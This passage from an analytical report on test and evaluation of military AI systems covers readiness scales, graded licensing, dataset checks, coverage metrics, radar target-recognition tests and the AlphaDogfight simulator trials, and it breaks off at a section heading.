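NASA's Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has been proven in operation. Defence agencies use them to decide what is mature enough to buy. At TRL 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI system can reach this level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

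This can happen because the level records where a system worked but not how far the success extends. A model that learned to recognise vehicles mostly from desert images could do well in a desert trial, earn TRL 7 and then struggle in a jungle. Nobody has to examine the training data to assign the level, so the lack of jungle images does not lower it. Browne, a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose five further criteria:

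- *Alignment:* the system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement. A loitering munition, for example, must respect no-strike zones.
- *Justified confidence:* test results from a wide range of conditions support relying on the system.
- *Governance:* named people are accountable for the system, control its versions, monitor it and can shut it down.
- *Data readiness:* the data cover the conditions of use. A drone whose developers trained it on summer images would score poorly for winter.
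- *Human readiness:* operators have the training and procedures to use the system properly, and know its limits.

In Browne and Bailey's scheme, a system must meet a minimum standard on each criterion. Ideally, an independent team would assess the system, to counter developers' optimism. A low score could stop deployment or lead to a warning against using the system in a particular condition. The team would reassess the system if it failed in a new way in service. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that some criteria are hard to measure. Governance can turn into box-ticking, and operators can't fully prepare until they have the system or a good simulator to train on.

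Browne, Pike and Bailey earlier put similar criteria into a scale of AI readiness levels in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) report in *RAIL* that their case studies include commercially mature systems at TRL 9 that scored as low as 1 on the AI scale. The two scales can therefore give very different results, but this does not show that the low-scoring systems failed more often in use, which a buyer would want the new scale to predict.

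Vasquez and colleagues built a nine-level scale from three other frameworks. A system first gets a provisional level based on the most realistic setting in which it has worked. Known weaknesses in six areas, such as data quality or the legal right to use the data, then cap that level. To reach level 9, a system in operation also needs monitoring for drift and a process for retraining or feedback. The level depends on how much the developers claim, so a technology may score high for a narrow task and low for a general version of it.

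The grader is a panel of language models that reads a written description of the project. If the description omits one of the six areas, the grade does not change. Developers who admit that their data are poor could therefore receive a lower grade than developers who don't mention their data. A military buyer would need to treat missing evidence as a reason to lower the grade.

| | Evidence-based licensure | Claims-based assurance | AI readiness criteria |
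|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Tate and colleagues | Kapusta and colleagues | Browne and Bailey |
| Object of the grade | Missions, conditions and ways of sharing work with people | Support for claims within a defined scope | Alignment, confidence, governance, data and people |
| Grader | A certifying authority | Stakeholders, under rules in the assurance plan | Ideally an independent team |
| Reasons to raise it | Proofs, test results, good record in service | Better evidence, or fixes that work | Wider testing, better data, trained operators |
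| Reasons to lower it | Failed retests, growing divergence from the oracle | Incidents, new risks, use outside the scope | New kinds of failure, gaps in data or training |
| After a change | Retest and license again; reset or recall if necessary | Reassess after major changes and revise the case | Reassess when monitoring reveals a new failure |
| Result | A licence with conditions | An accepted or rejected case | A profile that permits full, limited or no use |

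The schemes in the table overlap. A licence also rests on assurance cases, which an authority could use to decide what to permit. The five readiness criteria could serve as a checklist of what those cases must cover.

### What an overall grade can hide

Suppose a drone succeeds on 99 percent of day flights and 70 percent of night flights, and nine in ten of its flights are by day. Its overall success rate is about 96 percent, which would badly mislead a unit that flies only at night.

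A licence avoids this problem if night flying needs separate permission, and an assurance case avoids it if someone writes a claim about night flying. Readiness scales often use a minimum rule, where the weakest score sets the overall grade. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a similar rule for civil systems. Assessors rate each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and a rating of 1 or 2 at any stage limits the overall rating.

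The minimum rule prevents a good score on governance from making up for a bad one on data, but it does not help when the averaging happens within a single criterion. If assessors base "justified confidence" on all the drone's flights together, averaging hides the poor night results before anyone looks for the lowest score.

The rule can also combine different problems into one score. In the civil scheme, a 1 means the assessors did not have enough access to do their work, and a 2 means they had access and found the system below the industry's baseline expectations. Marking down a system that assessors could not properly inspect is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the number may think it is a worse product than one that scored 2. Publishing the separate scores would be safer, and Browne and Bailey's five criteria allow this.

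Separate grades need more evidence, however. Day or night, calm or windy, and open or obstructed ground make eight combinations. If each required its own 230 faultless flights (the number that shows 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence), the programme would need 1,840. Few programmes could fly that many after every update. Testers therefore need a justification for applying evidence from one condition to another, such as the one the stopping-distance formula provides for wind. Without one, they will probably have to keep the licence narrow.

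### Grades that only go up

A programme office has good reason to apply for a wider licence and little reason to ask for a narrower one. Favourable evidence also accumulates almost automatically while a system is in service, whereas someone has to notice and report a slow decline. Grades could therefore rise over the years while the system or its surroundings changed for the worse.

Each scheme allows a grade to fall. An authority can narrow a licence or recall a system, stakeholders can reopen an assurance case, and evaluators can reassess readiness. Vasquez and colleagues also describe an earlier scale for machine learning with "switchbacks", where a project returns to a lower level. But none of the schemes sets how much deterioration must lead to a lower grade, and Kapusta and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide who does what. A system reset to its original version may also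 perform worse against an enemy who has adapted since.

Richard and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard: setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The decision to field a system would then become "a continuing act". If an approval lapsed unless renewed, the programme office would have to show that the system still deserved its grade, instead of a tester having to prove that it didn't.

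### Who decides what is good enough

All three schemes depend on thresholds that somebody has to choose, so a critic could reasonably conclude that a grade is just an opinion. Browne and Bailey say a 5 percent error rate may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. They concede that nobody can say objectively how much alignment is enough. Tate and colleagues expect developers, testers and users to "know when they see it" once a system becomes dependable and capable enough to field. Kapusta and colleagues prescribe no acceptable level of performance or risk.

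Language models do not remove the problem. Vasquez and colleagues turn to them partly because expert panels are slow and inconsistent, but they also cite an earlier test in which a language model estimated ordinary TRLs for eight prototypes. The model matched the experts on four and was one level off on three more.

Pass or fail testing has the same difficulty, as the Army's change to the Q-53's reliability threshold shows. Grading requires more such judgements, so it matters more who makes them. Browne and Bailey address this well by using independent evaluators. Kapusta and colleagues instead have the developers set the criteria and procedures that stakeholders use to express their confidence. Unless someone else approves those criteria, the developers will have a large say in the standard their own system must meet.

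### The commander's yes or no

Testers can grade a drone on a fine scale, but a commander must still either launch it or leave it on the ground. She may not have time to read an assurance case and may just want to know whether the drone works.

With a licence, the commander can ask smaller questions that she can answer, such as whether it is daylight, whether the wind is below 10 knots and whether there are power lines on the route. She still decides yes or no, but only about one flight. A commentary in Lawfare recommends a similar change for legal reviews of military AI. Reviewers would ask whether a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context, rather than whether an AI can be trustworthy. Under claims-based assurance, the commander receives a yes that applies within a stated scope. Browne and Bailey would let her deploy a system that falls short on one criterion if the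 need is urgent, provided she knows about the shortfall and takes steps to reduce the risk.

Knowing the reasons behind a limit can help her when she is outside it. Suppose the wind is 12 knots, the drone's limit is 10, and soldiers nearby urgently need to know what is behind a ridge. Given the stopping-distance argument, and not just a refusal to obey or ignore, her staff can work out that reducing the drone's airspeed from 15 to 13.8 metres per second brings the risk of hitting a tree back to where it was.

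Graded approval works for a drone when its operator can measure conditions such as wind and daylight. Richard and colleagues consider whether testers could do something similar for agents in a headquarters by borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a written statement of the conditions in which a car is designed to operate, such as types of road, weather and speed. They see this as difficult because command situations are much harder to specify in advance and an enemy is trying to change them. An officer may be unable to tell whether today's problem falls within an agent's approved conditions. For now, graded approval is therefore more convincing for a drone with measurable limits than for a planning agent.

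### Trials so far

None of the three schemes seems to have had a published trial on a fielded military programme. A programme may have used one without disclosing it, but no public result shows whether graded approval leads to better decisions than a pass or fail verdict. Browne and Bailey recommend starting with pilot programmes. Kapusta and colleagues say their process needs more detail before anyone can apply it. Vasquez and colleagues tested their grader on graduate theses.

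The closest military work tests methods that a grading scheme could use. QinetiQ, a British defence contractor, says it developed a six-phase test process for Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and demonstrated it on cyber-defence agents that another organisation had trained. In *UK develops test and evaluation capability for autonomous systems*, Savage describes a trial at Radnor Range in Wales that combined live and simulated testing. Both sets of tests could supply evidence for a licence, but neither appears to have involved granting one. In civil government, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies templates for safety cases, a form of assurance case, to a system that evaluates tenders.

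Parts of the licensing idea have reached official guidance. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated testing, accumulating evidence and "ongoing validation" of a system's trustworthiness. The US military's safety boards for weapons, lasers and software could issue licences. Tate points out that they already work much like certifying authorities, though the services have not integrated them well with development and other testing. A US software programme trying graded approval would probably begin with its Test Strategy, which *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) identifies as a main document for turning AI assurance needs into planned tests. The programme could use this document to set the conditions of a first, narrow licence and the results that would oblige it to withdraw the licence.

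## Tests of data and models

A drone's first licence can cover only conditions backed by evidence. Much of that evidence can come from tests on recorded data, which cost far less than flight tests. Testers can run thousands of stored images through a model in an hour and sort the results by weather, terrain or time of day. The results depend on the images as well as the model, so testers have to examine the images first.

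### Why data need their own tests

Training examples replace part of a learned model's written specification, and mistakes in them can become mistakes in the model. Test images take the place of a test range, so if they all show desert, the model has been tested only on desert, however many images there are.

A Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.61, requires that models and data supporting the Department of Defense's decisions be verified and validated, and accredited for a specific use. The department's guidebook of February 2025 applies these steps to machine learning. Verification checks whether the data are fit to train and test a model, and validation checks whether they suit the mission. In accreditation, an authority approves the data for particular uses. The table lists the guidebook's checks as questions.

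| Property | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Are they accurate? | Do they distinguish what matters to the mission? |
| Format | Can developers train and evaluate a model with it? | (none) |
| Quantity | Is there enough to train the model? | Does it span the whole mission? |
| Content | Does it follow current AI standards? | Is it relevant to the mission? |
| Statistics | Are the data free of poisoning and unwanted bias? | Do they resemble real mission inputs? |
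| Lawfulness | (none) | Has someone dealt with secrecy, privacy and ownership? |

The guidebook is non-binding advice and does not name an office for each check. The military services and other parts of the department set their own procedures and decide who accredits. Ideally, developers document their data. Developmental testers review the documents, look for errors and gaps, and support verification and validation. According to the guidebook, testers are expected to insist on accrediting any data they hold back for independent tests. When the guidebook came out, the department had not issued official guidance on how to meet the requirement for data.

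Developers of road vehicles have more detailed guidance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes written requirements for datasets. Reviewers check that each dataset requirement traces back to a requirement for the AI system, in line with ISO/PAS 8800. For example, if the system must recognise vehicles in snow, the dataset would have to include images of snow, and a reviewer would notice if they were missing.

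### Checking a dataset

Testers can start by checking where the data came from. The guidebook recommends a data card, a short document that records who collected the data, when and why, how developers altered them, and any known weaknesses. A card might show that all the snow images came from one airfield in one week.

Detailed records can be much less useful when they lack context. MacAllister, Rupp and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a Scalable Data Analytics Pipeline for DoD AI/ML Applications*, describe the Air Combat Evolution programme, in which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed AI for air combat. The programme drew on more than a decade of data from large exercises such as Red Flag. The records detailed aircraft positions and shots but omitted the purpose of each exercise and the outcomes of the engagements. Training a model with rewards requires information about which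 side did well, so the omissions severely limited the data's use.

Testing the integrity of data also includes checking for deliberate tampering. An attacker could poison a training set by adding images of tanks that carry a particular mark but are labelled "lorry", and the model might then mistake any tank with that mark for a lorry. Plots and summary statistics can expose crude tampering, but a few plausible images among a million may escape notice. The guidebook suggests checking artificial images by comparing the main ways in which they and the real images vary, and by watching during training for a model that does better on the artificial ones.

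If 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 95 percent, and one that is right 94 percent of the time will probably fall short of a 90 percent requirement. A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes gets credit for repeating them. A label can also be accurate but useless for the mission, as "vehicle" is when the crew needs to tell a tank from an ambulance.

Testers can grade the labels by how carefully people checked them. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a vendor's paper on a language model for military users, sorts its test questions into three classes. Military experts write the "gold" questions and answers without AI. They review the "silver" ones, which people produced with AI assistance, but not the "bronze" ones. The vendor warns that AI assistance may bias even the silver sets, but gold sets cost much more to produce.

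The third check is whether the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in recommendations for Pentagon evaluators, distinguishes the variety of a test set from its size. More images reduce random error, but if they all show the same conditions, testers become more certain of a result that may be wrong under others. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, in the documentation for the data-checking tool DataEval, similarly states that a large dataset averages out random noise but not systematic bias.

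Military datasets often lack enough examples of the cases that matter most. RarePlanes is a public collection of satellite images of aircraft. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the collection's military classes are sparse and that models were expected to have trouble detecting them reliably. Copying the real world's proportions can make this worse. If one aircraft in a thousand is a bomber, a representative sample of 2,000 has about two. The guidebook warns that a representative dataset may be insufficient, or even counterproductive, for rare but important events. Including too many examples of a rare class can also cause false alarms. A model that has seen too many giraffes in training, for example, may report giraffes in pictures that have none.

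Testers then check that the developers did not train on the test data. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, and some of this can go to outside testers who withhold it from the developers. Splitting the data at random often makes the test too easy. If a drone films one lorry for a minute, neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a random split puts some in training and others in the test. Lincoln Laboratory suggests holding out entire categories during development, which could mean all images from one airfield.

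The effect of a familiar location can vary by target. *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, compares aircraft detection at new locations and at locations the model had already seen. Familiar locations helped only marginally for most types of aircraft but significantly for some, such as the Xian H-6, a Chinese bomber. A tester who looked only at the average could miss these differences.

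A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each truly 88 percent accurate, on the same 1,000 images and submits the one that scores best. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one scores 90 percent or more by luck. Similar versions make similar mistakes, which lowers the chance. Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to use a completely new test set once a developer has had access to the old one, even if they trust the developer.

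Finally, testers need to know which version of the data they used, because correcting 20 labels in a set of 1,000 can move a score by two percentage points with no change to the model. The Registry of Open Data on AWS lists 14,700 labelled aircraft in the real part of RarePlanes. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* gives just over 25,000 objects in 17,050 images, while *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) gives 8,525 images, exactly half as many. The researchers probably used different releases or cut up the same scenes differently. A test report that names only "RarePlanes" doesn't show which version was used. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) recommends version numbers for data as well as for code and models, starting as early as possible.

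### Desert and snow

Suppose a contract requires an image classifier to be right at least 90 percent of the time. Testers run it on 1,000 sound, unseen images, 900 from the desert and 100 from snow. It correctly classifies 864 of the desert images and 62 of the snow images.

| Condition | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Graded decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 864 of 900 | 96% | 94% to 97% | Approve |
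| Snow | 62 of 100 | 62% | 52% to 71% | Do not approve |
| All images | 926 of 1,000 | 92.6% | (depends on the mix) | (none) |

If testers give a single verdict, the classifier passes because 92.6 percent is above the required 90. With a graded verdict, they would approve it for desert and either keep it out of snow or let it make suggestions there that a person must check. The snow sample is small, but even the top of its interval is far below the requirement. The graded approval would also exclude jungle, where nobody tested the classifier.

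The single verdict also depends on how many snow images the testers happened to include. If *s* is the share of snow, the expected overall accuracy is

$$0.96(1-s) + 0.62s = 0.96 - 0.34s$$

The classifier's score falls below 90 percent once more than about 18 percent of the images show snow. The same classifier would therefore probably pass a test with snow in 15 percent of the images and fail one with snow in 25 percent. A unit that spends half its time in snow can expect a score of about 79 percent.

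Testers could reconsider the restriction after the classifier is retrained. With 100 new snow images, it would need to classify 96 correctly for the whole interval to lie above 90 percent. With 400 images, 372 correct (93 percent) would be enough. Both figures assume that the images are independent, which 400 frames from one flight would not be.

About a tenth of the images in RarePlanes show snow. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* tests a way to choose which weather to collect next and compares it with four fixed mixtures: all snow, no snow, half snow and the natural tenth. All five approaches performed about equally well up to a data size of 250. Developers who add a few dozen snow images will probably not see an improvement.

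Testers can search for failure conditions they don't already suspect. In *AutoODD* (2025), a language model looks for conditions in which an aircraft detector fails. It picks a combination, such as an industrial area at twilight under an overcast summer sky with heavy rain, requests a test image, and uses the result to choose the next combination. A failure on a single generated image suggests where to collect real images, but it does not establish a failure rate.

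### Counting combinations

Weather, light, terrain and range combine in far more ways than testers can photograph. Combinatorial coverage measures how many of these combinations a dataset contains. Software testers developed the approach because, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains, most software failures come from interactions between only a few factors. A test set that includes every pair of values can therefore find many faults without covering every full combination.

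*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset *D* as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

Here *t* is the number of factors in each combination, *D^t* is the set of such combinations in the data, and *U^t* is the set of all possible ones.

Test images might vary in four factors with three values each: terrain (desert, forest or town), weather (clear, rain or snow), time (day, dusk or night) and distance (near, medium or far). If all values can occur together, there are 81 full combinations but only 54 pairs of values, such as snow at night. Each image contains six pairs, so nine well-chosen images can include all 54, which gives 100 percent pairwise coverage. The same nine images contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples, so three-way coverage is 33 percent. If the classifier fails only on distant targets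 in snow at night, a test using these nine images could easily miss the failure.

A second measure in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, set-difference coverage, compares the data from the field with the training data. If *F* is the set of combinations in the field data and *L* the set in the training data, it is the share of *F* that is missing from *L*:

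$$\text{share missing} = 1 - \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}$$

where |*F* ∩ *L*| is the number of combinations that appear in both.

Suppose the training images show desert by day, desert by night and snow by day, and a unit uses the classifier in those conditions and in snow by night. One of the four pairs of terrain and time of day is missing from the training images, so the result is 25 percent. The tester then knows that she has no evidence for snow by night, and can either exclude that condition from use or collect data on it.

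She does not know how the classifier will perform in snow at night. Suppose it scores 97 percent in desert by day, 93 percent in desert by night and 90 percent in snow by day. If darkness lowers the score by four points wherever it occurs, the classifier should score 86 percent in snow at night. But darkness and snow together may lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and she cannot tell from the three known scores whether they do.

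In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025), Lanus and Freeman propose using combinatorial testing to study a model's operating envelope, how the model might perform outside it, and how to tell when the model is leaving it. The evidence on combinatorial coverage is mixed so far. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that the usefulness of coverage measures depends heavily on the dataset.

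Coverage is also the same whether a combination appears once or a thousand times. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied uneven frequencies with several classical machine-learning methods on a public dataset. Uneven data sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. This was a pilot study, but its results are a reason not to set a coverage percentage as a pass mark.

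The basic difficulty is that testers must name the factors in advance. In ordinary software, these are usually settings that the program uses, but a learned model may respond to something nobody listed, like the self-driving car that found the edge of the road by looking for rising ground. Some researchers have instead counted how many of a network's internal units a test set activates. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review, concludes that this does not improve test sets and sometimes leads to unrealistic test cases. Measuring coverage of named conditions is still useful for showing which ones nobody has tested, but the estimate of how well the model works has to come from the tests themselves.

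### Armoured vehicles on radar

Some of the clearest public results on military targets come from MSTAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar images of armoured vehicles. This type of radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) puts the accuracy of modern networks on MSTAR's standard test at about 99 percent.

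The standard test is easy. According to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images. Harder tests use 30 and 45 degrees. MSTAR's vehicles also stood in a single grass field, and the training and test images share background patterns. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well partly by using these patterns. Later researchers found that a network could beat chance using only the background.

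Testers can use two controls to check whether a model relies on the background to identify a vehicle. In one they remove the vehicle and keep the background, and in the other they do the reverse. If the model can still name the missing vehicle, part of its score comes from the background. A list of scores by weather or angle might not reveal this.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* also tests viewing angle on its own. The researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, compared 14 sets of training angles, tested every angle they had left out, and repeated each run three times. Accuracy depended on the gap to the nearest training angle, not on the number of training angles. Suppose a drone must work between 15 and 60 degrees and developers can collect training data at only three angles. Training at 15, 20 and 25 degrees would leave the 60-degree view 35 degrees from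 the nearest training angle. Training at 22.5, 37.5 and 52.5 degrees would keep every angle in the range within 7.5 degrees of one.

For this one factor, the result lets testers do something like the interpolation they use for aircraft. They could limit approval to angles within a certain distance of those the model was trained on, but they would still have to show that the pattern holds for their own radar and targets.

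*Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026) describes a test of a classifier on images damaged by compression. A drone with a weak radio link may have to compress its radar data before sending them. The researchers trained a small classifier on clean MSTAR images of three vehicles, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, froze it, and tested it on 300 other images at different levels of compression.

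| Radar data | Bits per sample | First classifier | Improved classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | (full data) | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Compressed with HEVC, a video format | 1.38 | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| Compressed with JPEG2000, an image format | 0.98 | 55.3% | 57.7% |

Guessing among three vehicles would be right about 33 percent of the time. The improved classifier was 3.3 points better on clean images but only 0.3 points better on the HEVC data, a difference well within sampling error. Its higher score on clean images therefore gave it little protection against compression. JPEG2000 used fewer bits but reduced accuracy less, so a licence should specify the compression format as well as limit the amount. The classifier was small, and a larger one, or one trained on compressed images, might do better.

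Testers separately check how small disturbances affect a model. They shift an image slightly, change its brightness or add noise, and record how accuracy changes as the disturbance grows. They hope for a gradual decline, which gives operators some warning. These tests cover only a sample of possible disturbances, so they can find failures but cannot rule them out. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no disturbance below a certain size will change a model's answer, though this is hard for large networks.

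An enemy won't rely on random noise alone. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack with metal corner reflectors, which return a strong radar echo. In the simulation, the researchers placed four reflectors within a few metres of a 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, facing in directions 90 degrees apart. As the radar moves round the vehicle and the echo from one reflector fades, the next takes over. The attack fooled the classifier on 71 percent of test images, almost as often as on the images used to design it. This suggests that the attack does not depend on a single viewing angle, although a simulation leaves out much that could go wrong in the field.

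A defender could retrain the model on images that include reflectors, and the enemy could then move the reflectors. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to measure how fast each side can adapt, instead of testing only against a fixed list of attacks. If the enemy needs a week to find a new trick and the developer needs three months to counter it, a good score against last year's tricks is little evidence that the model will withstand new ones.

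### Unfamiliar inputs and stated confidence

A model that fails in snow is much less dangerous if it can warn its operator. One way to provide that warning is to detect inputs unlike the training data. The system measures how much a new image differs from the images it was trained on, and refers the image to a person if the difference is too large.

Testers can evaluate such a detector by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose it correctly flags 80 of the 100 snow images and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 desert images. The classifier then handles the other 875 images by itself. If the flags are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes within each condition, it gets about 95 percent of these right. A person has to look at the 125 flagged images, and whether that is acceptable depends on how busy the person is. A detector can also miss the dangerous cases, because a model may fail on an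 image that looks ordinary. Testers can also try only the kinds of unfamiliar image they think of.

Many classifiers also give a confidence with each answer. Confidence is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which the model gives 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort *n* answers into *M* groups by stated confidence and calculate

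$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. Zero is the best possible result.

Suppose the desert-and-snow classifier gives 93 percent confidence to every image. All its answers fall into one group, in which 92.6 percent are right, so the overall error is only 0.4 percentage points. In snow alone, the error is 31 points. The overall error, like the overall accuracy, doesn't show how poor the results are in snow, so testers should calculate the error for each condition.

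Now suppose a second classifier makes the same mistakes but gives 96 percent confidence in desert and 62 percent in snow. Its calibration error is zero overall and in both conditions. An operator could set it to give no answer when its confidence is below 80 percent. It would then classify only the desert images, and 96 percent of its answers would be right. Although the two classifiers are equally accurate, the second would deserve approval for wider use, provided that its confidence also matches its accuracy in untested conditions, which the desert and snow tests can't establish.

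### What vendors let testers see

Testers can run the data checks only if they can see the data. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a contract's terms on access to training data limit how much verification and validation the government can do. Vendors may regard the data, and especially the methods for making artificial data, as valuable intellectual property. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) notes that secrecy may also prevent the Pentagon from giving developers mission data that would be useful for training.

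How much access testers need is debatable. The European Defence Agency's publication describes a toolkit from the German company IABG that checks accuracy, robustness and uncertainty. Most of its methods only require testers to feed images into the model and read its outputs. Porter and colleagues, who want testers to know how a system makes its decisions, think testers need more access than this. They want the government to own rights to decision-making software, and report that commercial secrecy has already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems work.

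Both are right about different tasks. With access only to inputs and outputs, testers can discover that a classifier gets 62 percent of snow images right, but not whether the training set contained any snow, or whether better results in forest came from the vehicles or the trees. In some programmes testers cannot even query the model separately. The guidebook advises them to test the complete system for typical machine-learning faults, such as large reactions to small input changes and very poor worst-case performance.

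A vendor could also share less than the full data. Set-difference coverage requires only a list of the combinations in the training data, so the vendor could supply that list and withhold the images. Testers would have to trust the list or inspect a sample. They can make sure the model has not trained on the test images by taking new images after the developer has frozen the model. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different degrees of openness, since better access may make testing faster and cheaper. The government has to do this before it signs the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

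### Secret data and mission results

Even a military service may be unable to use its own data. MacAllister and colleagues describe F-35 flight testing in 2022, when there were more than forty aircraft at six locations, with recorders that could produce hundreds of terabytes a week. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, data from developmental test aircraft went to one classified network, and data from operational test aircraft parked about a hundred yards away went to another. Data from Nellis Air Force Base went to a third. Transfers between the networks were exceptions, made by hand. MacAllister and colleagues thought this made it "virtually impossible" to adopt AI methods that need large amounts of data, although the aircraft's recording equipment worked well and used a common format.

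*EdgeRunner 20B*'s vendor keeps its military test questions hidden for national security reasons, which also makes it harder for other developers to train on them. Outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good, though US military members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

If no data exist for a new enemy system, testers have to use artificial images or related equipment, and a narrow licence should state this. The US rules for software programmes do not fully settle what counts as enough. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* finds that the core documents are less specific about acceptance criteria for varying conditions, and that supplementary guidance on AI testing provides the detail.

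Good data and a fair test can still lead to the wrong choice if the score does not reflect the mission. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If developers earn a bonus for detecting attacks, they will produce a detector that raises too many false alarms.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector takes one sample a minute. Version A catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of clean samples. Version B catches 95 percent and gives a false alarm on 0.01 percent. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and clean samples, A scores 99 percent and B about 97.5 percent. But in the field almost every sample is clean, so A would give about 14 false alarms a day and B about one a week. After a few days with A, many soldiers would probably stop putting on their masks when the alarm sounded.

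Which version is better depends on how bad a missed attack is, how tiring the masks are, and whether soldiers still believe the alarm. Under the guidebook, testers should settle such trade-offs with the people who will use the system and check that developers train the model to the same priorities. To find out whether soldiers still believe the alarm, testers need to watch them use the detector.

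## Simulation, flight and field trials

Testing a complete system can reveal faults in how its parts work together. Suppose a fighter's sensor locates other aircraft precisely, and its AI pilot flies well when given precise locations. Each can pass its own tests. But if a location takes a quarter of a second to get from the sensor to the AI pilot, and another jet is closing at 1,200 miles per hour, the AI pilot will misjudge the distance by 440 feet. Testers would discover this only after connecting the two. A full trial also includes the weather, the crew and sometimes an opponent who makes his own choices.

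Flights are expensive, so developers run other tests first. Shield AI, a US company that makes AI pilots, describes three steps in *Autonomy for the World*. It tests an agent in a digital simulation, then connects it to real aircraft hardware (a "hardware-in-the-loop" test), and only then flies it under supervision. A hardware test on the ground could expose the quarter-second delay, but it would not expose a mistake in the simulator's model of how the jet flies, because the flight is still simulated.

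A few live flights can show that a simulator is wrong, though they are too few to prove that an agent is reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95 percent of 10,000 simulated runs but in only 14 of 20 real flights. If the simulator's figure were right, a result that bad would occur in about one in 3,000 sets of 20 flights, so testers can safely reject the figure. If the agent had succeeded in all 20, testers using the zero-failure formula could have claimed only 89 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence.

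### Five wins in a simulator

The US military's best-known trials of an AI pilot were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had to work with incomplete exercise records. They began with the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights.

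Lockheed Martin's system was the runner-up. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that it also won all five of its fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. The system had learned by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. It set the throttle and the control surfaces fifty times a second.

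Nobody fired a gun, even a simulated one. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0 at 3,000. A pilot or agent lost by taking too much damage or by going below 1,000 feet. After five minutes the fight was a draw.

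These rules helped the AI. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and direction, with no sensor error. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers object that the human pilot had no such information. According to Defense News (2024), developers had not yet trained the agents to follow the rules that keep pilots from damaging the jet, or the safety rules for combat training. The simulator's score did not reward smooth flying, so an agent could learn manoeuvres that won fights but were rougher than any pilot would want.

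Five wins in a row are also a small sample. At 90 percent confidence, they show only that the agent would win at least 63 percent of fights against that pilot under those rules.

### Into a real F-16

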